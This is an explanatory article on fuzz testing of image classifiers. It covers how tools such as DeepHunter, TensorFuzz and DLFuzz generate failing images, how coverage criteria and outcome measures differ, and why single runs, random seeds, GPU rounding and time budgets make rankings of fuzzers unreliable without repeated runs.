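# Random seeds and repeated runs in fuzz testing of image classifiers

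## How a fuzzer tests an image classifier and what one run produces

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds faults in software by using a program called a fuzzer, which feeds the software a very large number of randomly altered inputs and records the ones that make it misbehave. Fuzzing has exposed thousands of bugs in ordinary programs. Since 2018 researchers have also applied it to image classifiers, the neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "7" or "stop sign". A classifier that fails on a strange picture usually returns a wrong label rather than crashing, and its output doesn't show that the label is wrong. Fuzzers for classifiers therefore start with pictures that the classifier labels correctly, change them a little, and assume that the correct label has stayed the same.

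A run is one complete execution of a fuzzer on one classifier, up to a fixed limit of time or iterations. Many of the fuzzer's decisions are random, so two runs of the same fuzzer on the same classifier can find different failures, and different numbers of them. Judging whether one fuzzer is better than another requires knowing what happens during a run and exactly what is counted at the end.

### Two meanings of "seed"

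The literature uses "seed" for two unrelated things. In programming generally, a random seed is the number that initialises a random number generator; the same number gives the same sequence of draws. In fuzzing, a seed is an input from which the fuzzer makes altered copies. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which describes one of the first fuzzers for neural networks, calls a single image a seed. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a critical study of experiments with fuzzers for ordinary software, warned that a fuzzer's performance on the same program can vary greatly with the seed. That warning is about the file the fuzzer starts from, not about random number generators.

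*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) uses "seed" in two senses. It reports ten runs on "random seeds from the MNIST dataset", which are randomly drawn pictures of digits, and a later experiment with a "fixed random seed", which is a number. From here on, "random seed" means only the number, and "starting image" means a correctly classified image from which a fuzzer makes altered copies.

### The loop on one picture of a digit

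Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled a 28-by-28-pixel image of a 7 from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. DeepHunter processes the image roughly as follows.

The fuzzer holds a pool of images, at first only the starting images, and picks from it. An image that it has picked often becomes less likely to come up again, though the chance never falls below a set minimum. (Strictly, DeepHunter picks a batch of images and samples from that, because a network can process many pictures in one go. The logic is easier to follow with one.)

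Next the fuzzer alters the 7 using one of DeepHunter's eight alterations, choosing both the alteration and its strength at random. It might, for example, rotate the digit by a few degrees. Four of the alterations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).

The fuzzer then checks whether the altered picture should still count as a 7. A program can't judge this directly, so Xie and colleagues limit the alterations instead. A picture may undergo only one alteration that moves pixels, such as a rotation, within ranges they assume to be harmless. Its pixel values may be changed repeatedly, but only within a bound. The bound is measured from the picture just after the rotation, because a rotation displaces nearly everything and would break the bound by itself. If fewer than a share α of the pixels differ from this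 reference picture, they may differ by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must differ by less than β × 255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For example, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, up to 39 of the 784 pixels may change freely, but if more change, every change must be smaller than 51 levels. When an altered picture fails the check, the fuzzer discards it and draws another alteration, up to a set number of tries.

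The surviving picture goes to the classifier. If the classifier labels the tilted 7 as "1", the picture is a failing image, and DeepHunter records it without adding it to the pool. If the label is "7", the fuzzer checks whether the picture raised coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the test images have exercised so far. If it didn't, the fuzzer discards the picture. If it did, the picture joins the pool, where the fuzzer may later pick it and blur it, then darken the blurred copy. A failing image can therefore result from several successive alterations to a starting image.

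The fuzzer repeats these steps until its budget of time or iterations runs out. Xie and colleagues gave each run 24 hours, while *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) stopped after 15,000 iterations.

The label check is the least reliable step. Wide limits give the fuzzer more failing images, but more of those images will no longer show what they showed at the start. How often that happens depends on the alterations. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) inspected all 366 failing images from *DLFuzz*, which makes changes too small to see, and found none that had changed its identity. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) bends the strokes of a digit instead of altering its pixel values directly. When ten people read a sample of the resulting failures, only about 70% still showed the intended digit. Vekariya and colleagues drop pixel limits because fog or motion blur would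 violate them. In one of their examples, the classifier takes a house number 6 for a 5 after an automatic contrast adjustment, although a person can still read it easily. A "failing image" is thus always a picture whose correct label the experimenters assume to be unchanged, and failure counts from two fuzzers with different limits do not measure quite the same thing.

### The designs of 2018 and their later stand-ins

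TensorFuzz adapted the loop from ordinary software to neural networks. It is more likely to pick images recently added to the pool, and it alters them by adding random noise, with an optional cap on the total change. Odena and Goodfellow also counted failures other than mislabelling. In one experiment, a failure was any image on which a digit classifier and a copy of it using lower-precision arithmetic disagreed. The two classifiers agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but for about 70% of the starting images tried, the fuzzer found a nearby image on which they disagreed.

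DLFuzz calculates how to alter a picture instead of altering it blindly. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which small pixel changes would most increase a chosen quantity. To get this quantity, DLFuzz adds up the scores of the labels ranked just below the current one, subtracts the current label's score, and adds a weighted sum of the outputs of some neurons it is trying to activate. A step in that direction pushes the picture towards both a wrong label and new coverage. Guo and colleagues count a failure whenever the altered picture gets a different label from the original, so they need no list of correct labels.

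These tools and DeepHunter still serve as baselines, the established methods against which researchers compare new ones. Chen and colleagues ran DLFuzz in 2025, and Vekariya and colleagues compared their own selection rule with those of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz in 2026. However, the baseline program is not always the original. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, found no official open-source version of DeepHunter and wrote a substitute within their own software. It handles one image at a time and returns failing images to the pool, whereas the 2018 design worked in batches and set failures aside. The version of TensorFuzz in *FuzzInsight* also differs from the original. It draws with equal probability from the five newest images and one other chosen at random, while the original paper gives each image a weight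 that decays exponentially with its age. Readers judging a comparison therefore need a description of the baseline as it was run.

### Coverage criteria

A coverage criterion is the rule that decides whether an image has exercised something new. The oldest one for neural networks is neuron coverage, from *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron here is one unit of the network, which outputs a number for each image, and it counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold *t*. For a set of images *T* and a network of *N* neurons,

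$$\text{neuron coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons that at least one image in } T \text{ activates}}{N}$$

If a starting image activates 5 neurons in a network of 8, coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If an altered copy then activates only 4 neurons, but one of them is new, coverage rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the fuzzer keeps the copy. Coverage accumulates over the whole run and never falls, so new neurons get harder to find.

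Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. A neuron with an output of 0.05 counts as covered at a threshold of 0, the example value in *DeepXplore*, but not at 0.1, the value that Zhang and Sui use. *DeepGauge* (2018) objected that the user picks the threshold and that the same one applies to every neuron, regardless of the size of that neuron's usual outputs. Coverage figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly for this reason. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random digits brought one MNIST classifier close to 100% coverage, while the 1,000 starting images of Xie and colleagues reached only 58% on theirs.

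Latent-space criteria score an image by its latent vector, the list of numbers that one late layer of the network produces for it, rather than by individual neurons. The score measures how unusual this vector is compared with those of the training images, for instance by its distance from the average vector of its class. *FuzzInsight* counts an altered image as progress when it scores higher than the image it came from.

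The choice of criterion can decide whether a run finds anything. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter under six criteria on one network that classifies small colour photographs. Five of the criteria each led to between 6,100 and 7,900 failing images, while neuron coverage led to essentially none. Under neuron coverage, no new picture activated a new neuron after 24 batches, so the pool stopped growing and every later picture was a single small alteration of one already in the pool. Experiments compare configurations, where a configuration is a fuzzer together with its settings, including the criterion and the picking rule.

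### What people count at the end

The simplest outcome is the number of failing images, which depends on what the fuzzer does after finding one. DeepHunter sets the image aside. Zhang and Sui's loop returns it to the pool with at least ten times the weight of an image that only raised coverage. The fuzzer is then likely to pick it again and can count its near-copies as further failures, so a large count may come from a few starting images.

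The failure rate corrects for this by measuring the share of starting images for which the fuzzer found at least one failing image. Vekariya and colleagues report it as "seed queue utilization". Chen and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the number of starting images, which gives the same result only if each starting image yields at most one failure. On the smallest of its MNIST networks, DLFuzz made 47 failing images from 20 starting images, so this division would give 235%. A failure rate is also hard to interpret without the number of iterations. An unguided generator that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline had a failure rate of 6% after 100 iterations and 70% after 1,000.

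The success rate over generated images is the share of all altered images sent to the classifier that were failing images.

An invented example shows how far these measures can part. Three fuzzers get the same 10 starting images and one minute each.

| Fuzzer | Images generated | Failing images | Starting images with a failure | Failure rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 3 | 30% | 6% |
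| B | 400 | 40 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| C | 200 | 30 | 5 | 50% | 15% |

Fuzzer A has a higher count than B but a lower failure rate, and B has a higher failure rate than C but a lower success rate. A is quick and keeps returning to three easy digits, B spreads its effort, and C spends longer working out each alteration. Someone who wants material for retraining the classifier may care about the count, while someone who wants to know how many ordinary pictures have a failure close by needs the failure rate. The success rate matters most when each query to the classifier takes a lot of time or money. If each fuzzer had been given a fixed number of images to generate instead of a minute, the count and the success rate would have ranked the fuzzers the same way, because each count would have been divided by the same number of images.

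In published results, the ranking of two methods can depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues ran DLFuzz and FGSM, a simple attack that follows the gradient, on the same 2,000 digits. DLFuzz found failures at a higher rate, 60.1% against 43.8%, but FGSM was faster, taking 0.37 seconds per failing image against 0.65.

Two other common outcomes are final coverage and time to first failure. Final coverage is the value of the coverage criterion when the budget ends. It measures how widely the run explored, but it is a poor substitute for counting failures. In one comparison by Zhang and Sui, every configuration reached 100% neuron coverage on traffic signs, but the best one produced about four times as many failing images as the baseline. Time to first failure is the clock time until the first failing image appears. It suits a user who only wants to know whether a classifier can fail, but it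 depends on the machine as well as the fuzzer. Because it also depends on a single event, one lucky alteration can shorten it, and it is undefined for a run that finds no failure.

### Running it again

Repeating a run can mean three different things. The first is running the fuzzer again with the same random seed, machine and software. This should produce the same images in the same order, as far as the hardware allows. If it does, the experimenters know that they can reproduce their own result, but they learn nothing about how much the result varies. For that purpose, ten identical runs are no more informative than one.

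A run with a new random seed keeps the same configuration, classifier and budget but changes the random choices. Fuzzer A might find 60 failing images in one run, 48 in the next and 71 in the one after. This is the kind of repetition that matters for comparing fuzzers, because it shows how much results can vary under one configuration. "Repeated runs" means runs of this kind unless otherwise specified.

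In a replication, another team repeats the study on its own machines, often with a classifier it has trained itself and sometimes with code it has rewritten from the published description. This tests whether a finding holds outside the laboratory that reported it. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers for ordinary software, notes that the randomness of fuzzing makes results hard to reproduce, and it restates earlier advice to repeat each experiment several times. Replication and repeated runs depend on each other. If a second team gets 48 failing images where the first reported 60 from a single run, nobody can tell whether the replication has failed or whether the same fuzzer's results normally vary that much between runs.

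## Why comparing single runs can name the wrong winner

If chance alone can turn 60 failing images into 48, a gap of that size between two fuzzers is weak evidence that one is better. The probability that a single run of each puts them in the wrong order depends on how much better one truly is and how much results vary from run to run, and it can be calculated if both are known.

### The chance of a reversed ranking

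Suppose fuzzer A finds 1,050 failing images per run on average and fuzzer B finds 1,000, so A is truly better by *P* = 5%. If each fuzzer's count has a standard deviation of 50 across runs, the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 5% for both.

Now run each fuzzer once and subtract B's count from A's. Over many such pairs the difference averages 50. The two runs are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(50² + 50²), or about 71. B comes out ahead whenever the difference falls below zero, which lies 50/71, or about 0.71, standard deviations below the average. If the counts roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that happens in 24% of pairs. In general,

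$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{P}{\sqrt{2}\cdot CV}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With a true lead of 2% and the same CV of 5%, the chance of a wrong order rises to 39%, which isn't much better than tossing a coin.

If the experimenter runs each fuzzer *k* times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of each average shrinks by a factor of √*k*, so the quantity inside Φ grows by the same factor.

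| True lead *P* | CV | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 6% | 1% | under 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 36% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 2% | 5% | 39% | 26% | 19% | 10% |

The chance of a reversal depends only on the ratio of *P* to CV, so doubling the CV has the same effect as halving the lead. To keep that chance below 5% with one run each, the true lead must be at least 2.3 times the CV. The formula is less reliable for lopsided outcomes such as time to first failure, where a few very slow runs can raise the average far above the time of a typical run.

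A reversed result looks no different from a correct one. When A's true lead is 2% and the CV is 5%, B wins 39% of single-run comparisons, by a measured average of 5%. When A wins, its measured lead averages 6.4%, more than three times the true one. Chance routinely produces gaps of 5% here, so a gap of that size does not rule out luck. One run each of A and B also can't show which row of the table applies, because estimating the CV takes at least two runs of the same configuration, and two give only a rough estimate.

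Only one of the gaps in Zhang and Sui's main comparison is large enough to trust from single runs. The comparison gives one count per configuration and no measure of spread. It tests a baseline that works on one image at a time against two variants that work in batches. One variant changes all pixels by steps of the same size, and the other fits the step to the range allowed for each pixel. On traffic signs, the baseline found 19,229 failing images and the variants found 73,316 and 75,208, roughly four times as many. Even if the counts had a coefficient of variation (CV) of 30%, a single-run comparison would rank the baseline above either given variant only about 1% of the time. The two variants differ by 2.6%. If that is the true difference, a CV of 3% would put the worse variant ahead in 27% of single-run comparisons.

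Other results from the same study suggest caution about ranking the variants. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, the per-pixel variant led by 2% in the main comparison, but the uniform variant led at five of the six settings in a separate experiment that varied step size. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the per-pixel variant led by 9%. But when Zhang and Sui made five runs per configuration there to study batch size, they found no statistically significant difference between the variants at any batch size. Five runs can miss a small real difference, and the settings may explain part of the change. Single runs are enough to support Zhang and Sui's conclusion that the gain over the baseline comes mainly from batching.

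### The best of many runs

The risk grows when an experiment compares many configurations, because the one with the best result is likely to have been lucky as well as good. If seven equally good configurations, each with a CV of 3%, are run once each, the top run will on average be about 4% above the true mean they share. This is because the highest of seven draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. The bottom run will be about as far below the mean, so the best and worst runs will differ by roughly 8%. With 20 equal configurations, the top run would on average be 5.6% above the mean.

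A table of these seven results would look like a ranking, even though the differences are due to chance. If the experiment were repeated with new random seeds, the first winner would, on average, score only the common mean, and would have a one-in-seven chance of winning again.

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage criteria in this way, reporting one figure per configuration without stating the number of runs. Criteria that did not achieve the highest coverage were typically within 5% of the one that did. Seven equally good criteria with a coefficient of variation of about 2% would spread out about that far by chance. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that the criteria reach comparable coverage, which is a safer reading than naming the criterion with the highest number in each column as the winner.

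Uneven effort creates the same bias but is harder to notice. Researchers often try several versions of their own method, keep the best, and compare it with one run of a baseline. If they try seven versions that are all exactly as good as the baseline, the new method will still have the highest of the eight runs seven times out of eight. With a CV of 3%, its best run will again beat the baseline by about 4% on average. Researchers can do this without intending to mislead, since trying several settings is an ordinary part of development.

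Trying several random seeds and keeping the best result has the same effect. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of how the random seed affects the accuracy of image-recognition networks, describes reporting a single run as common practice in computer vision. A reader who sees only one number can't tell whether it came from the only run or from the luckiest of ten. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the winner from one set of runs and then measuring both it and the baseline on a new set.

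### Reversals in ordinary software fuzzing

The best direct evidence of reversals comes from fuzzers for ordinary software. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, George Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018. Seventeen did not mention the number of runs, and they inferred from context that each had used one. Of the 15 papers that used several runs, 12 gave no measure of how much the results varied.

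Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with AFLFast, a variant of it. They generally ran each configuration at least 30 times, for 24 hours per run, and counted the inputs that crashed the program. On FFmpeg, a program that processes video, AFL's best run found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst run found about 150. Someone who saw only those two runs would conclude that AFL was far better. Yet the medians were 382.5 for AFL and 369.5 for AFLFast, and a statistical test gave a *p* value of 0.379, which means that if the two fuzzers were equally good, differences at least that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

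Klees and colleagues chose that pair to show the extremes. An experimenter drawing one run of each fuzzer at random would have a 1 in 900 chance of getting it. For FFmpeg, though, a more typical pair would be almost as uninformative, because each fuzzer would win nearly half the time.

In their tests on nm, a program that lists the contents of compiled code, AFLFast typically found almost three times as many crashes as AFL, with medians of 1,239 and 448. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found around 800, so comparing those two runs would have given the wrong winner. Such reversals were rare, because the *p* value for nm was below 10⁻¹³, and 30 runs of each fuzzer can give a value that small only if AFL wins fewer than about 3% of the 900 possible pairings. Comparing a single run of each would nearly always have identified the better fuzzer, but nobody could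 have known that from the two runs alone.

Fuzzing evaluations improved only partly after 2018. *SoK*, the later review of these evaluations, covers 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, 21 papers did not state the number of runs, and 63% used no statistical test.

Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) at EURECOM, a French research institute, have since tested whether even 20 runs settle a ranking. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, they argue that researchers had paid little attention to where the randomness comes from and how large it is. The usual statistical tests can indicate whether a difference is likely to be real, but when they find no difference, the fuzzers may be equal or there may have been too few runs to tell them apart. The team therefore set out to measure the variation and work out how many runs a comparison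 needs.

For the rankings, Zhang and colleagues used old results from FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers. Between mid-April and early June 2021, researchers had run nine experiments there with identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. They planned 20 runs of every fuzzer on every program in each experiment, but some runs failed to finish. Zhang and colleagues ranked the fuzzers in each experiment by their median code coverage, the amount of the program's code that the inputs exercised. The ranking stayed the same across the experiments on only one program, the image library libpng. In one case, a fuzzer fell from second to ninth when the experiment was repeated on another day.

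That result is less damning than it sounds, because eleven fuzzers form 55 pairs and swapping just one pair changes the ranking. On some programs, nearly all the fuzzers had reached the same limit. On one of them, a parser from the Linux component systemd, four of the five fuzzers in the paper's table averaged 639 or 640 units of coverage. A swap between fuzzers that close has no practical importance, and even a fall of several places may involve only a few units of coverage.

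Still, a researcher who publishes the winner of such an experiment may be reporting a chance result. On the web-transfer program curl, the fuzzer Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May 2021, but the order was reversed on 29 May. Results on curl varied little from run to run, with a CV of about 0.5% for each fuzzer, but the difference between the fuzzers was even smaller. Their average coverage over all the experiments was 17,965 and 17,960, a difference of 0.03%. With these figures, the formula above gives a 44% chance of a wrong order even when the experimenter averages 20 runs. The EURECOM team compared medians, for which the chance is similar, and differences between the machines may add to it.

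By contrast, on libpcap, a library that captures network traffic, AFL's coverage had a CV of 63%, but one run of each fuzzer would be enough to separate them because AFL averaged 102 units against 4,443 for AFL++. The reliability of a comparison depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation, so the CV alone is not enough to judge it.

All of this evidence concerns crashes and code coverage in ordinary programs. The same arithmetic applies to fuzzers for image classifiers, but the CVs don't carry over because these fuzzers alter different inputs and count different failures.

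### Where one run is enough

One run is enough to show that a failure exists. The fuzzer outputs the images it found, so anyone can feed a failing image to the classifier again and see the wrong label. If a person agrees that a slightly rotated 7 is still a 7 and the classifier labels it as another digit, the classifier has a fault, however lucky the fuzzer was to find that image. That single image is enough to file a bug report or refute a claim that the classifier correctly classifies digits after small rotations.

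This argument does not extend to failures that a run misses. If fuzzer B finds one kind of failure in half of its runs, a single run misses it half the time, and three runs all miss it one time in eight. "Only fuzzer A found this failure" is therefore a much weaker statement than "fuzzer A found this failure". Similarly, a single run that finds no failures is poor evidence that the classifier is sound.

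Luck can still affect long runs, despite a second common argument that they even it out. Klees and colleagues considered this argument as a possible justification for the single runs in their survey, but rejected it because their own runs still differed widely after 24 hours. The argument would hold if every altered image were an independent attempt. If each attempt had a 10% chance of causing a failure, 10,000 attempts would give an average of 1,000 failures with a standard deviation of 30, a CV of 3%. With a million attempts, the CV would be 0.3%. A generator that alters the same starting images at random, without learning from its results, behaves roughly like this.

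Running a guided fuzzer for longer can make each run steadier without making the runs agree, because what it finds early affects what it tries later. Pólya's urn is a simple model of this. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the share of red balls barely moves, but it may have settled at 20% in one run and at 70% in another. Zhang and Sui's loop creates a similar feedback by giving extra weight to failing images. In ordinary software, Zhang and colleagues counted the inputs the fuzzer executed on two programs. The coefficient of variation of that count was much higher after two hours than after 15 minutes.

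Long runs converge when the outcome has a ceiling. Zhang and Sui's configurations all reached full neuron coverage on traffic signs, and further runs would hardly change that, but an outcome can't be used to rank fuzzers that all reach the maximum. A longer budget can also change which fuzzer is better. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm from three sample files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, with a median of 4 crashes to 0. After 24 hours AFL led by 14 to 8, and both differences were statistically significant. The longer runs compared the two fuzzers at a different time budget, and that comparison still needed repeated runs to support it.

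Many studies of image classifiers rely on a large number of images instead of repeated runs. *SINVAD* (2020), which describes a search-based generator of test images, acknowledges that chance affects some of its results, but argues that with at least 1,000 images the researchers could be fairly confident that the overall trend was stable. The argument is good when a method treats each image separately. If each of 1,000 starting images has a 60% chance of yielding a failure, independently of the others, the failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Chance is then very unlikely to reverse a 10-point gap between two such methods, but it would still reverse a 2-point gap 18% of the time.

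By this standard, the 16-point gap that Chen and colleagues found between DLFuzz and FGSM is about ten times its standard deviation, so one run is enough to rank those two methods on that classifier.

The argument is weaker when images share a pool. An early success with one image can draw effort away from hundreds of others, so 1,000 images are no longer 1,000 independent trials. Using more starting images also removes only some kinds of luck. Vekariya and colleagues started from every test image that the classifier labelled correctly (9,860 for MNIST) so that no fuzzer benefited from a lucky subset, but their fuzzers still chose images and alterations at random after that.

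Using several datasets gives better protection if the results agree. If two fuzzers are equally good, one of them will still win on all four of four datasets one time in eight, so that result is only weak evidence. A more detailed pattern can be convincing. In Vekariya and colleagues' results, the same five criteria ranked highest for neuron coverage, in the same order, on three of the four datasets. Luck alone would produce that match less than one time in a million. The pattern could still come from something systematic in how they measured coverage, which repeated runs would not detect either. On another measure, which scores how improbable an image's latent vector is given the training images, no criterion won on more than two of the four datasets. Agreement across datasets also supports only a general claim, and can't show which fuzzer is better on a particular dataset where the gap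 is small.

The last argument against repeating runs is that it takes too much computation. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a generator of images on which two classifiers disagree, and reports that further repetitions would have been computationally demanding and were unnecessary for reliable conclusions. Stopping early can be reasonable if the completed runs differ little compared with the gap between methods. A researcher with a single run cannot make that case, because one run shows no variation. Repetition is sometimes feasible even with a large dataset. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compared four generators on three datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet-1K, and repeated the experiments ten times.

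Repeating runs takes much longer for some configurations than for others. The slowest criterion Vekariya and colleagues tested divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,500 sections and checks which ones the images have reached. A run with it on CIFAR-100 took six and a half days, so ten runs would occupy one machine for 65 days. A run with their fastest criterion, the latent-space distance from the class average, took 126 minutes, so ten would take 21 hours. A single run of each is enough to show that the first is far slower, since the times differ by a factor of 74. On the house-number dataset, however, their two fastest criteria took 144 and 146 minutes, a difference Vekariya and colleagues rightly call negligible.

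## Where the randomness enters and what a fixed random seed reproduces

A fuzzer makes thousands of random choices in a run. A fixed random seed repeats only the numbers that come from the generator it initialises, so choices that use another generator can still change. Runs can also differ for reasons that no random seed controls, such as the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers or how busy the machine is. An experimenter who wants to repeat a run exactly has to seed every generator and deal with these other sources of variation.

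### Choosing the images

The first random choice often comes before the fuzzer starts, because many studies draw a random subset of the test images as starting images. Vekariya and colleagues had 9,860 correctly classified MNIST images to start from. If two experimenters each drew 1,000 of these at random, their subsets would share about 100 images. Saving the list of starting images removes this difference. Starting from all 9,860 also removes it if their order stays the same, because the same random position in a reordered list can pick a different image.

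The fuzzer then has to pick an image from its pool, again and again. DeepHunter gives each image *s* a value that falls as the fuzzer alters it more often:

$$P(s)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{g(s)}{\gamma} & \text{if } g(s)<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma\\[4pt] p_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *g*(*s*) is the number of times the fuzzer has altered the image, γ sets how fast the value falls, and *p*<sub>min</sub> is the minimum value. The values do not add up to 1 across the pool, so a program has to convert them into probabilities before it picks an image at random. The simplest way is to divide each value by their total.

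Suppose γ is 20, *p*<sub>min</sub> is 0.1, and the pool holds three images that the fuzzer has altered 0, 5 and 19 times. Their values are 1, 0.75 and 0.1, or 54%, 41% and 5% of the total. The generator returns a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.541 selects the first image, one between 0.541 and 0.946 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. If the number is 0.60, the fuzzer picks the second image and alters it once.

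Picking the second image lowers its value to 0.70, which raises the first image's chance of being picked next to 56%. If the first random number had been 0.50, the fuzzer would have picked the first image instead, and that image's chance would have dropped to 53%. If the next random number is 0.54 in both cases, the fuzzer picks the first image in the original run and the second image in the alternative run, because the earlier picks changed the chances differently.

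TensorFuzz's rule, as Vekariya and colleagues implement it, favours the newest images. The fuzzer draws from a reservoir of *m* images, made up of the *m* − 1 newest and one picked at random from the whole pool of *n*. The chance that a given image comes next is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{next})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{m}+\dfrac{1}{mn} & \text{for each of the } m-1 \text{ newest images}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{mn} & \text{for each older image}\end{cases}$$

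By default, *m* is 6. With 1,000 images in the pool, numbered in order of arrival, the reservoir contains images 996 to 1,000 and one drawn from anywhere in the pool, say number 412. A second draw picks one of the six with equal probability, so five times out of six the fuzzer alters one of the five newest images. Each older image has a 1 in 6,000 chance of being altered per pick.

Luck should therefore affect the two rules differently. Under the reservoir rule, an image that happens to enter the pool immediately gets about a sixth of the picks, until newer images displace it. DeepHunter's rule lowers an image's chance of being picked if the fuzzer has picked it often, but every altered copy starts with its own count of zero, so the descendants of one lucky starting image can still fill much of the pool. Vekariya and colleagues designed a third rule, Equalized Sampling, to prevent this. It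 counts alterations per starting image and skips an image once its starting image has had more than 100.

Zhang and Sui instead use a rule that reinforces early success. A picture that raises coverage gets a weight of 10, and a failing image gets 100. Each picture's chance of being picked is its share of the total weight. In a pool of 99 pictures with a weight of 10 and one failing image with a weight of 100, the failing image has about a 9% chance of being picked.

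### Altering the image

After picking an image, DeepHunter randomly chooses a type of alteration and then its strength. Four of the eight types move the image's pixels, for example by rotating it, and the other four change pixel values. If all eight are equally likely, the first alteration of a starting image has an even chance of moving its pixels. DeepHunter doesn't allow a second such change, so all images derived from the altered one are then limited to changes in pixel values.

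Each time a picture fails the label check, the fuzzer draws a new type and strength of alteration. If all choices use the same generator, one extra rejection shifts every later choice two places along the sequence of random numbers. Slightly tightening the pixel limits may therefore produce an entirely different run, even with the same random seed. Using separate generators for picking images and altering them limits this effect.

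Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer draws one random number per batch to choose how to alter the images. With probability 0.5 it follows the gradient, with probability 0.3 it adds random noise, and with probability 0.2 it pushes each pixel up or down at random towards the edge of its allowed range. On TinyImageNet, a batch contains 199 images, so the fuzzer uses the same method on all 199.

A fuzzer that follows the gradient also starts with a random change, shifting every pixel by up to η in either direction. It then takes *T* steps of size 2η/*T*, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Together the steps can move a pixel by up to 2η, enough to carry it from one end of its starting range to the other. But the gradient can point in different directions at nearby points, so two random starts from the same image may lead to different pictures, and perhaps only one of them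 will get a wrong label. The plain form of FGSM takes a single step from the original image and needs no random number.

### Rounding errors and the clock

A graphics processor (GPU) may return different outputs even when the random numbers are identical. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

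Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), explain why GPU results can vary between runs even with a fixed seed. In some operations, parallel threads add their results into one memory location in no guaranteed order. A second cause is autotune, a feature that times several methods for an operation on first use and keeps the fastest. The fastest method may differ between runs, and different methods can round differently.

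These errors usually affect only the last digits and rarely change a label, but a fuzzer has sharp thresholds that can make them matter. With an activation threshold of 0.1, a neuron with an output of 0.1000001 counts as activated and one with 0.0999999 does not, so a rounding error can decide whether a picture raises coverage. Rounding can also change the picture itself, because Zhang and Sui's gradient steps use only the sign of the gradient. A pixel becomes a full step brighter if its gradient is +0.0000001 and a full step darker if it is −0.0000001.

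If a run has a time limit, the number of images it tries can vary even with the same random seed. Zhang and Sui's loop stops after 60 seconds. Their variant with equal steps for all pixels tried 395 images per second on TinyImageNet, or about 23,700 in a minute. If another program slowed the machine by 5%, the fuzzer would try almost 1,200 fewer images. As long as no choice inside the loop depends on the time, the slower run produces the same images in the same order but stops earlier in the sequence.

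In Zhang and Sui's study, differences in speed may explain the differences in the number of failing images found. On traffic signs, the equal-step variant tried 407.3 images per second. If each of the three networks had its own 60 seconds, the variant tried 73,314 images in total, and the reported number of failing images is 73,316. Almost every altered image must then have been a failure, so the failure count was practically a measure of speed. The variant with a separate step size for each pixel found 2.6% more failing images and was also 2.6% faster. It does at least as much arithmetic per image, so its lead could come from the state of the machine during the run. Comparing the variants on a fixed number of images would show whether speed explains the lead.

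Under Vekariya and colleagues' budget of 15,000 iterations, a busy machine lengthens the run but does not change which images the fuzzer tries. An iteration budget does not account for differences in speed, which matter to someone with a deadline, so a clock budget can be the right choice for comparing practical usefulness. The experimenter can still make a clock-limited run repeatable by recording how many iterations it completed and using that number as the limit for the rerun.

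### How one early difference spreads

A single changed decision matters because the fuzzer builds later pictures from earlier ones. Suppose that in one run a blurred 7 just activates a new neuron and enters the pool, while in another run a rounding error leaves the neuron just below its threshold and the picture stays out. The pools now differ, so the next random number may select different images in the two runs. Their altered copies may activate different neurons, which changes which pictures enter the pool next.

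The original DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues, adds a whole batch of altered pictures to its pool if any one of them raises coverage, and otherwise discards the batch. A borderline output from one neuron can therefore determine whether an entire batch enters the pool.

The order in which the fuzzer tries images also affects which ones it keeps. If two images activate the same new neuron and no other new ones, the fuzzer keeps only the one it tries first. Two runs that try them in opposite orders therefore end up with different pools but the same neuron coverage. For a fixed set of images, neuron coverage doesn't depend on the order, because it only counts the neurons that at least one image has activated.

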